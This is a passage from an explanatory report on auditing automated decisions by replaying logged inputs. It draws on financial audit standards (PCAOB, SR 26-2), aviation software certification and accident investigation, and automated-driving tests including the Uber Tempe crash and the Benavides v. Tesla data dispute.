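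People also respond to rules. If the lender announces a 40% cap, it will attract applicants at 38% who didn't apply in March, and some people at 41% will pay off a small debt first. As Kroll and colleagues note, tax authorities keep parts of their audit rules secret partly because they expect people to adjust. Simulations that replay recorded traffic have a similar problem, because the recorded drivers can't react to a car that now behaves differently.

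Robodebt's predicted savings never appeared, partly for this kind of reason. According to the Royal Commission's overview, matching three years of old tax and benefit records produced 866,857 possible overpayments, and the government expected a wider package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. The matching showed which records disagreed, but a disagreement did not necessarily mean an overpayment. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files from each year, and those had probably yielded most of the money. The planners expected people to resolve the remaining discrepancies online, but only about 40% made contact in the 2015 pilots, and the department later had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

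### Discrimination outside the code

Kroll and colleagues argue that their tools for procedural regularity can also certify other properties of a rule if a second program can check for them. For instance, a lender could prove that its rule never reads the applicant's gender while keeping the rule secret. For discrimination more broadly, they call the available solutions "less robust", because a program can check fairness only if someone first defines it precisely, and people disagree about the definition.

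In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, Kim (2017) objects that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. The causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code, so a carefully designed system may still reproduce old prejudices. Kim concludes that someone has to observe the actual outcomes.

Kroll and colleagues discuss New York's stop-and-frisk programme. From 2004 to 2012, 83% of the people police stopped under the programme were Black or Hispanic, compared with 52% of the population. A model trained on those stops could learn to send officers after the same groups. Replaying its decisions on records from the same period would not reveal this bias, because the records contain it too.

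Once someone has found a gap in outcomes, replay can help explain it. Suppose the lender had 500 applications each from women and men, and refused 150 of the women and 100 of the men. Switching the recorded gender changes no decisions. Running the batch again without the one-year job condition cuts the refusals to 105 women and 95 men, so that condition accounts for most of the gap. The lender still doesn't know whether time in a job predicts repayment well enough to justify the difference. The replay also leaves out women who never applied because they expected a refusal.

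Kroll and colleagues also say that fairness should always remain open to review after the fact, so they and Kim are closer than their exchange suggests. They differ more sharply over what an organisation may do with the findings. Kroll and colleagues read *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about race and employment, as a reason to build in non-discrimination at the design stage. Kim calls this a misreading, arguing that the ruling concerned an employer that had acted against identifiable individuals because of race, and that the law still lets organisations revise an algorithm for future decisions. If Kim is right, the lender may replay its old cases, find the condition responsible and drop it for later applicants.

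## How financial auditors use re-execution

Financial auditors also redo parts of their clients' work to see whether they get the same result. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for auditors of listed companies, defines what this check involves and what an auditor has to verify first. Its standards don't cover audits of individual loan decisions, but they address a similar problem, because the auditor must draw conclusions from records that the audited company kept.

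### Recalculation, reperformance and the other procedures

The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, describes two procedures that repeat earlier work. Recalculation means checking the mathematical accuracy of information. Reperformance means independently repeating a procedure or control that the company's staff originally performed. A control is a step meant to prevent or catch errors, such as comparing an applicant's stated income with a payslip.

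In the invented loan case, dividing 1,500 by 4,000 again is recalculation. Repeating the comparison that a clerk should have made between the application and the payslip is reperformance. Replaying the refusal resembles both, because it repeats the arithmetic and applies the 36% cap again. However, the replay uses the lender's own program, so it is independent of the lender's staff but not of its code.

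The standard lists five other procedures:

| Procedure | What the auditor does | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, data or physical assets | Reads the payslip behind the income figure |
| Observation | Watches people carry out a procedure | Sits beside a clerk who enters applications |
| Inquiry | Asks people who know about the matter | Asks loan officers when they override the program |
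| Confirmation | Gets a written answer directly from an outside party | Asks the old lender what the applicant owed on 3 March |
| Analytical procedures | Looks for figures that don't fit a plausible relationship | Asks why refusals doubled in a month when applicants' finances had not changed |

Confirmation would have been the most direct of these procedures for finding the repaid car loan. The PCAOB notes that observation covers only the moment when the auditor is watching, and that people may work differently when watched. It also notes that asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works.

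The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's controls over its financial reporting, ranks four tests by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. From least to most, they are inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance, which is a form of re-execution. The ranking applies only to tests of whether a control is effective, which the PCAOB divides into design and operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors when people operate it as intended, and it operates effectively if people actually operate it that way.

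Reperformance mainly tests how a control operates. The PCAOB lists inquiry, observation and inspection as ways to test its design, and recommends walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the financial records. A walkthrough usually includes some reperformance, but the auditor also questions staff at each important step. In the loan case, their answers could reveal that officers sometimes withdraw approvals by phone, which a replay would not show. Robodebt's averaging program had a faulty design, but it would have passed a test of operation because it did what its designers intended.

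The PCAOB also bars auditors from inferring that a control works because other tests found no errors. They have to test the control directly. Suppose the lender requires a second officer to approve every override of the program. If 300 replays all match, those cases may not have included any overrides, so the matches don't show whether the second officer would have stopped an improper one.

### Checks on the data before the re-run

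A lender's log is what the PCAOB calls "information produced by the company." Under paragraph .10 of AS 1105, an auditor who uses such information as evidence must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them. The auditor must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

Auditors test a log's accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To test accuracy, they can pick an entry and trace it to outside evidence, such as a payslip for a recorded income. To test completeness, they have to start outside the log, for instance with the letters that applicants received, and check that each one has an entry. A replay tests neither, because the inputs and the output it checks both come from the log.

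The lender's record gives only the total of the debts, which is enough to replay the decision but not to find out which debt was wrong.

The credit file is harder to classify, because an outside company produced it but the auditor gets it from the lender. Until recently, PCAOB standards had no specific rule for such material. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) added one, paragraph .10A, because a company could alter outside data before handing them over. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year, the 2026 accounts are the first it covers. The auditor has to do two things:

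1. Find out where the company got the information and how it received, stored and processed it, including what kind of changes it made.
2. Test whether the company modified the information and what effect that had, or test the company's controls over receiving, storing and processing it.

In the PCAOB's example of a customer's purchase order, the auditor can compare the data in the company's system with the order the customer originally submitted. The auditor can also get the same information directly from the outside source. For the loan, the auditor could compare the stored credit file with the bureau's original message or with the bureau's own copy from March. If the lender had changed debts of 1,000 to 1,500, either comparison would reveal the change.

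Neither comparison would reveal the repaid car loan, because the bureau's copy contained the same error. Under a more general rule in AS 1105, evidence is usually more reliable when it comes from a source that is knowledgeable and independent of the company. The credit bureau was independent of the lender but had only second-hand information about the loan.

The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) later softened this requirement. The PCAOB will not object if an auditor skips the separate testing in the second step after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. The auditor must still understand the source and the company's process. This exception saves work on routine documents, but it would be hard to justify in a dispute where the lender has a motive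 to change the file.

Another rule in AS 1105 is that an auditor needs less additional evidence when the existing evidence is good, but "obtaining more of the same type" cannot make up for poor quality. Thousands of matches therefore cannot make up for a log that the lender could have fabricated. The same applies to adding up Horizon's entries again in Castleton's case.

An auditor may also want to use one replay for several purposes, such as checking that version 2.3 works and that the lender treated applicants correctly. The PCAOB allows this only if the procedure achieves each purpose. A match may be enough to show that the version works, but the auditor would still have to check the inputs and the rule to conclude that applicants were treated correctly.

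### When last year's test is enough

Re-testing every automated control each year would be expensive, so AS 2201 allows a shortcut called benchmarking. The auditor tests a program once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that it still works without repeating the test, on two conditions:

- The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
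- The auditor verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline test.

The reasoning is that a fully automated control isn't subject to fatigue or carelessness, as a clerk's work is. If it handled a calculation correctly last year and nobody has changed it, it should do the same this year. Auditors therefore need almost all of their new evidence to be about whether anyone has changed it. The PCAOB suggests a report of compilation dates, which show when programmers last turned the source code into the program in use. Benchmarking works especially well for purchased software that the vendor does not let customers modify. If the lender's programmers can install new code without approval or a record of the change, last year's test is weak evidence about this year's program.

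An unchanged program can give wrong results if it depends on data that have changed. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. Suppose a bank has lent $200 million at 6%, so the program should calculate $12 million a year. If someone enters 5.6% in the table by mistake, it calculates $11.2 million. The program's compilation date has not changed, and a replay with the recorded table also gives $11.2 million. The auditor therefore has to check the rates, for example against the loan contracts, as well as the program. The 36% cap in the lender's settings needs the same kind of check.

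Even an unchanged program with a correct table can fail when it receives a new kind of input. The PCAOB describes a control designed for a file of only positive amounts, which stops working when the company starts recording credits as negative amounts. Suppose the lender's program adds up each applicant's monthly payments, and the bureau starts listing refunds as negative payments. For an applicant with payments of 1,500 and a refund of 100, the program now calculates debts of 1,400, or 35% of income, and approves the loan although the regular payments still exceed the cap. The auditor therefore has to establish a new baseline from time to time. How soon depends on factors including the strength of the company's controls, the changes made and the consequences of an error.

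Benchmarking suits the invented debt rule well, and could also suit an open language model if the lender keeps the weights, software and instructions unchanged. It works poorly for a closed model, because the lender's controls over program changes don't cover the provider's changes, and the auditor normally can't inspect the provider's controls. With any language model, the prompt instructions and retrieved documents are like the rate table, because editing them can change decisions without changing the model.

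Auditors who use benchmarking also assume that an unchanged program behaves as it did in the baseline test. If a model's output varies from run to run, the baseline would have to include an estimate of how often each output occurs.

### Three ways to test a client's program

Auditors have three common techniques for testing a program by running data through software. They differ in who supplies the data and who supplies the program.

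| Technique | Data | Program | Can it reveal a fault in the client's program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Cases the auditor invents | The client's | Yes, if one of the cases triggers the fault |
| Parallel simulation | Real transactions | The auditor's own | Yes, if a real transaction triggers the fault |
| Re-running the client's program | Real transactions | The client's | No, unless the auditor has another source for the right answer |

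Suppose the lender's policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 36% of income, but the programmer mistakenly made version 2.3 round the ratio to a whole percentage first. An applicant earning 4,000 with debts of 1,456 has a ratio of 36.4%. The program rounds this to 36%, which does not exceed the cap, and approves the loan.

With test data, the auditor works out the right answer from the policy before running the program. At 36.4%, the auditor expects a refusal, so the approval reveals the fault. But the auditor has to think of testing a case close to the limit, because tests at 30% and 40% would give the right answers and miss the rounding. Test data can also include situations that a replay of the log would miss because they have not yet occurred, such as negative debts or an income of zero.

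In a parallel simulation, the auditor writes a separate program from the policy and runs the logged applications through it. The program refuses the applicant whose ratio is 36.4%, but the log shows an approval, so the auditor investigates. The auditor doesn't have to guess where the fault is, but the method finds it only if at least one real applicant had a ratio above 36% that rounded down to 36%. It also takes more work, because the auditor has to build a program. If the auditor and the lender's programmer misread the policy in the same way, both programs will give the same wrong answers.

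Re-running version 2.3 on the logged application gives 36% and an approval, as recorded. This ordinary replay matches because the same fault is present both times. Test data and parallel simulation can show that the program departs from the policy. Replay can show whether the logged decisions came from that program, because it can reveal a changed output, an undisclosed override or a different version, none of which test data would show.

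Parallel simulation is harder to apply to a language model that judges applications, because nobody can write an independent program that should agree with the model's judgement every time. An auditor could run a second model on the same cases, but a disagreement would not show which model was wrong. The technique still works for parts of the task that have a definite rule. If the lender tells an agent never to approve applicants whose debts exceed 36% of income, a program of a few lines can check every logged approval against that limit. For the parts that need judgement, test data are more useful. Khatchadourian's 108 invented situations, each with a correct verdict under a written rule, are an example.

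### How many decisions to replay

The PCAOB allows auditors to test every item, select specific items or draw a sample. It mentions testing every item as an option when the auditor can automate the procedure effectively, and replaying a simple rule is an obvious candidate. It also found in its research that auditors already sometimes use software to analyse all the transactions in an account. Auditors still need to sample when each replay requires an expensive model, or when someone has to check each input against an outside source.

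If a share *p* of the logged decisions would produce a mismatch, and the auditor replays *n* of them chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one mismatch is

*P*(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If 1% of the decisions in a log don't match their re-run results, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one mismatch. This formula assumes that the log is much larger than the sample. For a log of only 1,000 decisions with ten mismatches, the chance is about 97%.

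To have a 95% chance of finding an error, an auditor needs a sample of about three divided by the error rate. For an error that affects one decision in 1,000, that is about 3,000 replays. A sample of 300 would find it only about 26% of the time.

If all 300 replays match, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below about 1%. A log of 100,000 decisions could still contain almost 1,000 mismatches. If three of the 300 replays don't match, the best estimate of the rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 200 to 2,900 decisions in that log.

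Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the purpose of the audit. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to matter to people who use the accounts, and under AS 2201 a control can be effective even if it occasionally fails. A few hundred wrongly refused loans might hardly affect a large bank's accounts, but each person refused has a reason to object. A sample large enough for an opinion on the whole log may also omit a disputed decision, so the auditor has to replay that decision separately.

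Selecting specific items can work better than random sampling when the auditor suspects a particular problem. To look for the undisclosed 33% cap, the auditor can replay every refusal with a ratio of 36% or less. Under the official rule there should be none, so even a few would be informative. But the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from such a selection to the whole population. If 40 of 50 selected refusals produce a mismatch, the auditor can't conclude that 80% of all the lender's decisions would.

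The lender also should not know in advance which decisions the auditor will choose. Under AS 2201, auditors should vary their tests from year to year, partly to make them unpredictable. For a replay, this means the auditor draws the sample after the lender has finalized the log.

This arithmetic doesn't cover decisions missing from the log. If the lender recorded 100,000 decisions and left out another 1,000, no sample drawn from the log can include a missing one, however large it is. To find them, the auditor has to sample from an outside list, such as the credit bureau's record of the lender's requests. If that list contains all 101,000 applicants and the auditor checks the log for 300 of them chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing decision is about 95%.

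### What US bank supervisors ask for

In April 2026, three US banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which replaced 2011 guidance called SR 11-7. The agencies were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

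The guidance describes validation, the process of evaluating whether a model works as expected, and ongoing monitoring. It has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and the tests its developers ran.
- Outcomes analysis: the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened in reality.
- Ongoing monitoring: the bank checks whether the model still performs well as its customers, products and markets change.

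A replay supplies little of this. Suppose a credit-scoring model predicts that 100 of 2,000 borrowers will default, and 160 do. All 2,000 scores may match on replay, because the program calculated them as designed. Outcomes analysis would show that the predictions were too low, and a review of conceptual soundness might explain why, for example if the developers had used data only from years with low unemployment. Replay can still help with these tasks by confirming which version of the model produced the predictions.

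The agencies also want "effective challenge", which is critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. They acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code or data for a model it buys from a vendor, but they still recommend that the bank learn about the model's design and performance and monitor its results. A bank can do this even when the vendor's secrecy prevents it from recalculating a score, as in the Houston case.

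The guidance covers only some of the decision procedures that a bank might replay. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it covers a statistical credit score but probably not the invented debt rule. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies regard them as new and fast-changing, though banks should still use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

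The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess such systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework's sixteen components include testing, documentation and auditability, and independent challenge. It suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would do more harm, however advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt the scope and frequency of model checks to a system's non-determinism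 and to continuous vendor updates, both of which make past decisions hard to replay. Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

### Reconstructing trades

Financial markets have more specific rules for recording automated decisions. After US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, regulators took almost five months to publish a full account, partly because they had to gather order data from many sources. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 613, which led to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of orders. The rule requires exchanges and brokers to report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order, with a timestamp, by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the next trading day. In the European Union, Article 17 of the directive known as MiFID II requires firms that use high-frequency trading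 to keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and to provide them to the regulator on request. With such records, a regulator can reconstruct the sequence of orders and check whether an exchange matched buyers and sellers according to its rules. The regulator cannot replay a trading program's decision to place an order from these records alone, because they do not contain the program or all the data it used.

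### Audit requirements and replays of AI decisions

The table compares what the PCAOB and the US banking agencies ask for with what replaying an AI system's logged decisions usually supplies. The SR 26-2 entry is advice rather than a requirement.

| Source | What it asks for | What a replay usually supplies |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB, AS 1105 | Accurate and complete company data | Takes the log as given; may reveal a wrong output but not a false input or a missing decision |
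| PCAOB, AS 1105 | Data with enough detail for the purpose | Fails if the log lacks thresholds, reference tables or stored memory |
| PCAOB, AS 1105 | A check on whether the company altered outside data | Uses the company's stored copy without comparing it with the original |
| PCAOB, AS 1105 | Better evidence, not just more of the same kind | Can produce thousands of matches that all depend on one log |
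| PCAOB, AS 1105 | Independent execution, when the auditor uses reperformance | An independent run of the company's own program, including its faults |
| PCAOB, AS 1105 | Further work when pieces of evidence conflict | A mismatch to investigate, but often no explanation for it |
| PCAOB, AS 2201 | Tests of both design and operation | Evidence about operation only |
| PCAOB, AS 2201 | Proof that a benchmarked program has not changed, and checks on the data it depends on | Good evidence about the version if the auditor has a trustworthy copy; little for a closed model |
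| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | A comparison of the model's outputs with real outcomes | Nothing about outcomes, though it can confirm which outputs the model produced |

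## How replay is used in aviation and automated driving

After an accident, investigators use recorded data to reconstruct the automated decisions of aircraft and self-driving cars. Aviation relies mostly on checking software before anyone flies with it. Developers of automated cars routinely replay logged drives, but this is harder than replaying a single loan application because a car's decisions change what it encounters next.

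### What a flight recorder keeps

A flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and control positions in a memory unit built to survive a crash. US rules require at least 88 kinds of measurement on airliners built since August 2002, and the recorder must hold at least 25 hours of data. A separate recorder captures cockpit sound.

Investigators combine these data with other evidence. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The recorder showed that two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air had disagreed by about 21 degrees, and that a flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Investigators could not tell from the recorded data why one sensor was wrong, so they used repair records to trace the error to a replacement sensor that a workshop had miscalibrated.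 They also used simulator sessions to study what the pilots had faced. In other accidents, investigators find damage in the wreckage that no sensor measured, such as a crack in a turbine blade.

Flight recorder data are usually too sparse to re-run the flight software exactly. US rules require the recorder to store vertical acceleration eight times a second, but altitude and airspeed only once. If a flight-control program reads the airspeed 50 times a second and the recorder keeps one of those readings, 98% of the program's airspeed inputs are missing. The recorder also rounds its values and generally leaves out the program's internal memory, such as averages built up from earlier readings. Investigators can still feed the data into a simulator and see whether a suspected cause produces roughly the recorded flight path. Because the match only has to fall within a tolerance, more than one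 cause may fit.

### Checking the software before it flies

Aviation authorities want evidence about software before an aircraft carries passengers. The standard they accept for this in the United States and Europe is DO-178C, published in 2011. It sets stricter demands for software whose failure could do more harm, from Level E (no effect on safety) up to Level A (a catastrophe). For the higher levels, the work goes roughly as follows:

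1. The developer writes down what the software must do, first in general and then in detail.
2. The developer links each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. The links also run backwards, so that every piece of code has a requirement behind it.
3. Testers write the tests from the requirements and run them.
4. The developer measures which parts of the code the tests exercised, and has to account for any part they missed.

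The required coverage depends on the level. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. Level A adds that each condition within a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself. Take again the lender's program with both the 36% cap and the one-year job condition. For an income of 4,000, these three tests are enough for Level A coverage:

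| Test | Monthly debts | Time in job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 2 years | Approve |
| 2 | 1,500 | 2 years | Refuse |
| 3 | 1,300 | 6 months | Refuse |

The first two tests produce both outcomes, so they satisfy Level B, but they do not show whether the job condition works. The third test differs from the first only in the time in the job and ends in a refusal, which shows that this condition affects the outcome. A decision with 20 independent conditions needs at least 21 such tests, while testing every combination would take more than a million.

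Measuring coverage can also expose a hidden rule. If the lender's written requirements mentioned only debts, tests based on them would not need to include a case whose outcome depends on the job condition. The coverage report would show the code for that condition as untested, and the developer would have to remove or justify it. A replay of the March refusal would match the logged result whether or not the hidden condition was there.

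DO-178C therefore provides evidence about situations that have not occurred, and about whether the code does anything its requirements don't call for. Replaying past operation provides neither, because it covers only the inputs the system received. But tests based on requirements can't show that the requirements are right. The program on the Lion Air aircraft acted on a single sensor's reading because its designers had specified that. Its tests and an exact replay could both have matched the specification even though the design was dangerous.

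### Recording for machine learning in aircraft

Code coverage provides little information about a neural network's behaviour, because almost the same lines of code run for every input and the behaviour depends on many learned parameters that nobody can trace to individual requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance for "Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications", in which AI assists people (Level 1) or works with them as a team (Level 2). EASA asks developers to provide a way to record and retrieve the operating data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how its user interacted with it. Data that are good enough for an explanation may not be enough to re-run the system. For example, an investigator might be able to explain a bad approach from a log of detected runways with confidence scores, but would need the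 camera images to run the network again.

In November 2025, EASA followed this with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, a general framework with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 12, the logging rule. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to incorporate the framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation, so what each kind of operator has to record depends on that second proposal.

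In a 2026 summary, EASA lists the evidence it expects, including performance monitoring, configuration control, and controls on how developers collect, select and label data. Configuration control means tracking exactly which version is in use. This would give an investigator the *v* in the first section's formula, but a replay would still need all of *x*.

### Where a replayed drive stops fitting

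An automated car records camera images, radar signals and readings from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Developers can feed these recordings back into the same version of the driving software, which is an ordinary replay, or into a new version to check whether it recognises a cyclist that the old one missed. The recording remains valid as long as the car would have moved the same way it did when the recording was made.

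Once the new software brakes or turns differently, the recorded scene no longer matches what the car would encounter. Suppose a car was travelling at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed, and neither braked. If the new software brakes at 3 metres per second squared, then after *t* seconds the car is ½ · 3 · *t*² metres behind its recorded position. After two seconds it is 6 metres behind, and the next recorded image shows the road from a place the car hasn't reached. After about 3.7 seconds it is 20 metres behind, and the following car, which repeats its recorded motion and cannot brake, drives into it.

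A software agent has a similar difficulty when new code makes a request that is not in the record. For a car, though, every later input may be wrong, since all of them depend on where the car is. Developers have three main ways of dealing with this, which *DriveE2E* (2025), a paper on testing driving software, compares:

| Test | What the software sees | Other road users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
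| Fixed-log test | Recorded images | Follow their recorded paths | The software's choices have no effect on the scene |
| Mixed test | Simulated images from the car's new position | Follow their recorded paths | Nobody reacts to the car |
| Reactive simulation | Simulated images from the car's new position | A program controls them | The program may drive or walk unrealistically |

A fixed-log test also misses excessive caution. *WorkIng* (2026), which presents a test set of highway work zones, points out that the log determines how far along the route the car gets. The test therefore can't detect software that would avoid collisions by hardly moving.

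### How well fixed-log tests predict driving

The oldest fixed-log measure is the distance between the path the software plans and the path the human driver took. It is a poor measure, partly because there is often more than one safe way to drive. Newer tests score the planned path on whether it collides or leaves the road, and on progress and comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses other researchers' published figures to compare both kinds of measure with results from a reactive simulation of 220 short routes.

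Rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the systems in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The newer score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulation across eight driving systems. For a good distance measure, the correlation should be close to −1, because a smaller distance is supposed to mean better driving. The reported correlation for the distance measure was −0.36 across seven systems, although the listed figures give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

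The 0.90 is also uncertain, because with eight systems the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.5 and almost 1. The two tests ranked some systems differently. SafeDrive had the best results for avoiding collisions, but it dropped from third on the fixed-log score to fifth in the simulation. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulation's penalty for driving too slowly. Across the eight systems, the fixed-log score for progress predicted the simulation results much better (0.83) than the score for avoiding collisions (0.45). All eight scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little difference to predict from, so the lower figure doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

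*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends log-based testing with a second stage that tests the software again from artificial viewpoints near the recorded path. The resulting scores correlate strongly with those from a full simulation, while the older fixed-log measures show almost no correlation.

The newest result, from November 2026, concerns the mixed test. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and tested four driving systems in them. They ran each of 656 episodes twice, first with the other vehicles following their recorded paths and then with those vehicles braking when something blocked them.

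| Episodes with a collision | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The tested car's fault | 113 | 139 |

With recorded traffic, 30% of the episodes included a collision that was not the tested car's fault. In 98% of these collisions, a recorded vehicle ran into the back of the tested car, as in the example above. Hard braking came before only 6% of them, so driving more slowly than the original car was usually enough to cause one. Nearly all of these collisions disappeared when the other vehicles could react.

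Li and colleagues also conclude that recorded traffic hides collisions the tested car causes. Their data are too weak to support this, because the rise from 113 to 139 could be chance (the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2 to +10 percentage points). The four systems ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, though the gaps between adjacent systems were too small to be sure of the order. Recorded traffic may therefore be enough for a developer to identify the best system but not for an investigator to determine why a car crashed. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic.

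The simulated images also get worse as the car leaves its recorded path. Li and colleagues found that one system could stray 3 metres and another 2 metres before detecting noticeably fewer objects. They used these limits to mark every simulation step as trusted or not, and 36% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened in steps that were not trusted. Poor image quality may have caused those collisions. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends backing any claim about a driving system with at least one test on real logs and one in a reactive simulation.

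### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the system registered. These are the main steps:

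| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere; standing still beside the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere; standing still beside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere; standing still partly in the car's path |
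| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not recognize that she was crossing the road. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. After that second, full braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow full braking just to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

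The system reported no faults during the trip. Replaying the same version on the same sensor data would presumably have produced the same classifications and the same late reaction, because they followed from the system's design.

Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere. According to Uber, this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided the crash. The NTSB describes a simulation of the circumstances that used the pedestrian's known positions. This may be a less demanding test than running the new software on the raw sensor data. Uber ran the test itself, and its engineers already knew the exact situation in which the old version had failed.

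Once the new software acts differently from the old, the recorded scene no longer shows what would have happened, but that hardly matters here. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 80 metres away, and at 20 metres per second it could stop in about 29 metres even at the old version's braking limit. The result would therefore be the same however the woman reacted to a braking car. It depends almost entirely on whether the new software would have recognised her in time.

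Volvo's simulation depended more on how the pedestrian moved. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere. Volvo tested what that braking would have done in 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. In the simulation, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking pace. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the braking without relying on these assumptions by driving a real car of the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

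### What the car's data left open

A camera inside the car showed that the operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds, but it did not show what she was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let operators report unusual events. The tablet's data showed no such activity. Records that the police obtained from streaming companies, which had no part in the test, settled the question by showing that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

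Investigators also couldn't tell from the car's data why so much depended on one person, so they turned to interviews and company documents. These showed that Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months earlier, that supervisors rarely watched the videos from the inside cameras, and that the company had no safety division. The NTSB concluded that the operator's failure to watch the road was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Investigators still could not determine whether the pedestrian failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

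### Who holds the record: Benavides v. Tesla

Uber gave its data to the NTSB, but the plaintiffs in a Florida lawsuit against Tesla spent years trying to get the data they needed. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on hit a parked car in Key Largo. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

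*Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a *Washington Post* article by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that moments after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla, which included what its cameras had detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him some data and told him they were corrupted. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot.

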